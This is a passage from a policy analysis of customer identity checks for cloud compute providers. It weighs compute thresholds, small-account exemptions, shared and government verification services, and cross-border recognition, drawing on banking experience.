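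None of this shows what customer checks would do, because the 2024 proposal never took effect and Europeans had other worries, such as American access to their data. The November 2026 rule also gives customers less reason to switch providers. A Swiss company that moves from Amazon to a Swiss provider would avoid an American identity check on cloud accounts, but the Swiss provider still has to answer questions about its customers if it wants to buy Nvidia's chips.

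### Remedies and what they give up

A compute threshold limits full checks to large customers. In the example with 980 individuals and 20 companies, checking only the companies would save the provider 5% of its costs but spare 98% of customers the check. The provider would give up the chance to identify people who do harm with little compute.

A rule could exempt small accounts from even the light check. Suppose the exemption covered customers who rent up to eight H100s at a time. Eight H100s running for a year at 40% of peak speed would perform about 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A restricted company would need 95 such accounts to exceed the US limit of 12,000,000 TPP, so the provider would have to watch for linked accounts. The exemption would help students and hobbyists a great deal, but a hacker could use it just as easily.

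Exempting small providers altogether, which Commerce rejected, would be riskier because a customer could rent a large cluster from one of them without any check.

If many providers accepted the same check, customers would not have to repeat it. Five providers that each spend $50 checking the same customer spend $250 in total, while a shared service might do the work once. The World Bank recommends such services for banks, and US banking rules already let a bank rely on another regulated institution's identity check under certain conditions. But the savings are not guaranteed. Six Nordic banks founded a shared service called Invidem in 2019 and decided to close it about three years later. A shared service, like a shared register of abusive customers, would also spread its mistakes, because an impostor who fooled the service could rent from every member.

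Public verification services can be cheaper still. Australia's government lets approved businesses check whether the details on an identity document match official records. A small provider could use such a service instead of building its own system for spotting forgeries. But the check wouldn't stop someone using stolen details, and it can't help people the state has never registered. The government might also learn who is opening cloud accounts, though a signed credential could avoid this.

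Countries could also recognize each other's checks, so that an American provider would accept one done in Japan. Voci points out that the cloud industry has no international standard comparable to those for banks. He suggests that exemptions could depend partly on whether a country has a legal-assistance agreement with the United States or has joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Investigators could then at least ask a foreign government for the customer's name. But each country would depend on the others' enforcement, and customers from countries outside the arrangement would still face full checks.

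Banks' experience suggests that providers might not trust such an arrangement even if governments did. In the World Bank's survey on money-transfer firms, 85% of responding governments thought banks could rely on official supervision of those firms, but only 48% of the banks agreed. Providers would probably repeat each other's checks unless the law protected them when they reasonably relied on someone else's.

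Cheaper checks could also make providers less eager to drop customers. The World Bank's *De-risking in the Financial Sector* cites its 2018 finding that global banks saw accounts for foreign banks as low-margin and high-risk, and suggests that lower costs might help. When a bank still wants to drop a customer, the World Bank's earlier report recommends limits or trial periods instead of closure, at least three months' notice, and a clear reason. A cloud provider could offer the same to a customer with incomplete paperwork. But with three months' notice, a customer who is attacking someone could continue for far too long, and a barred company with enough chips could finish training a model.
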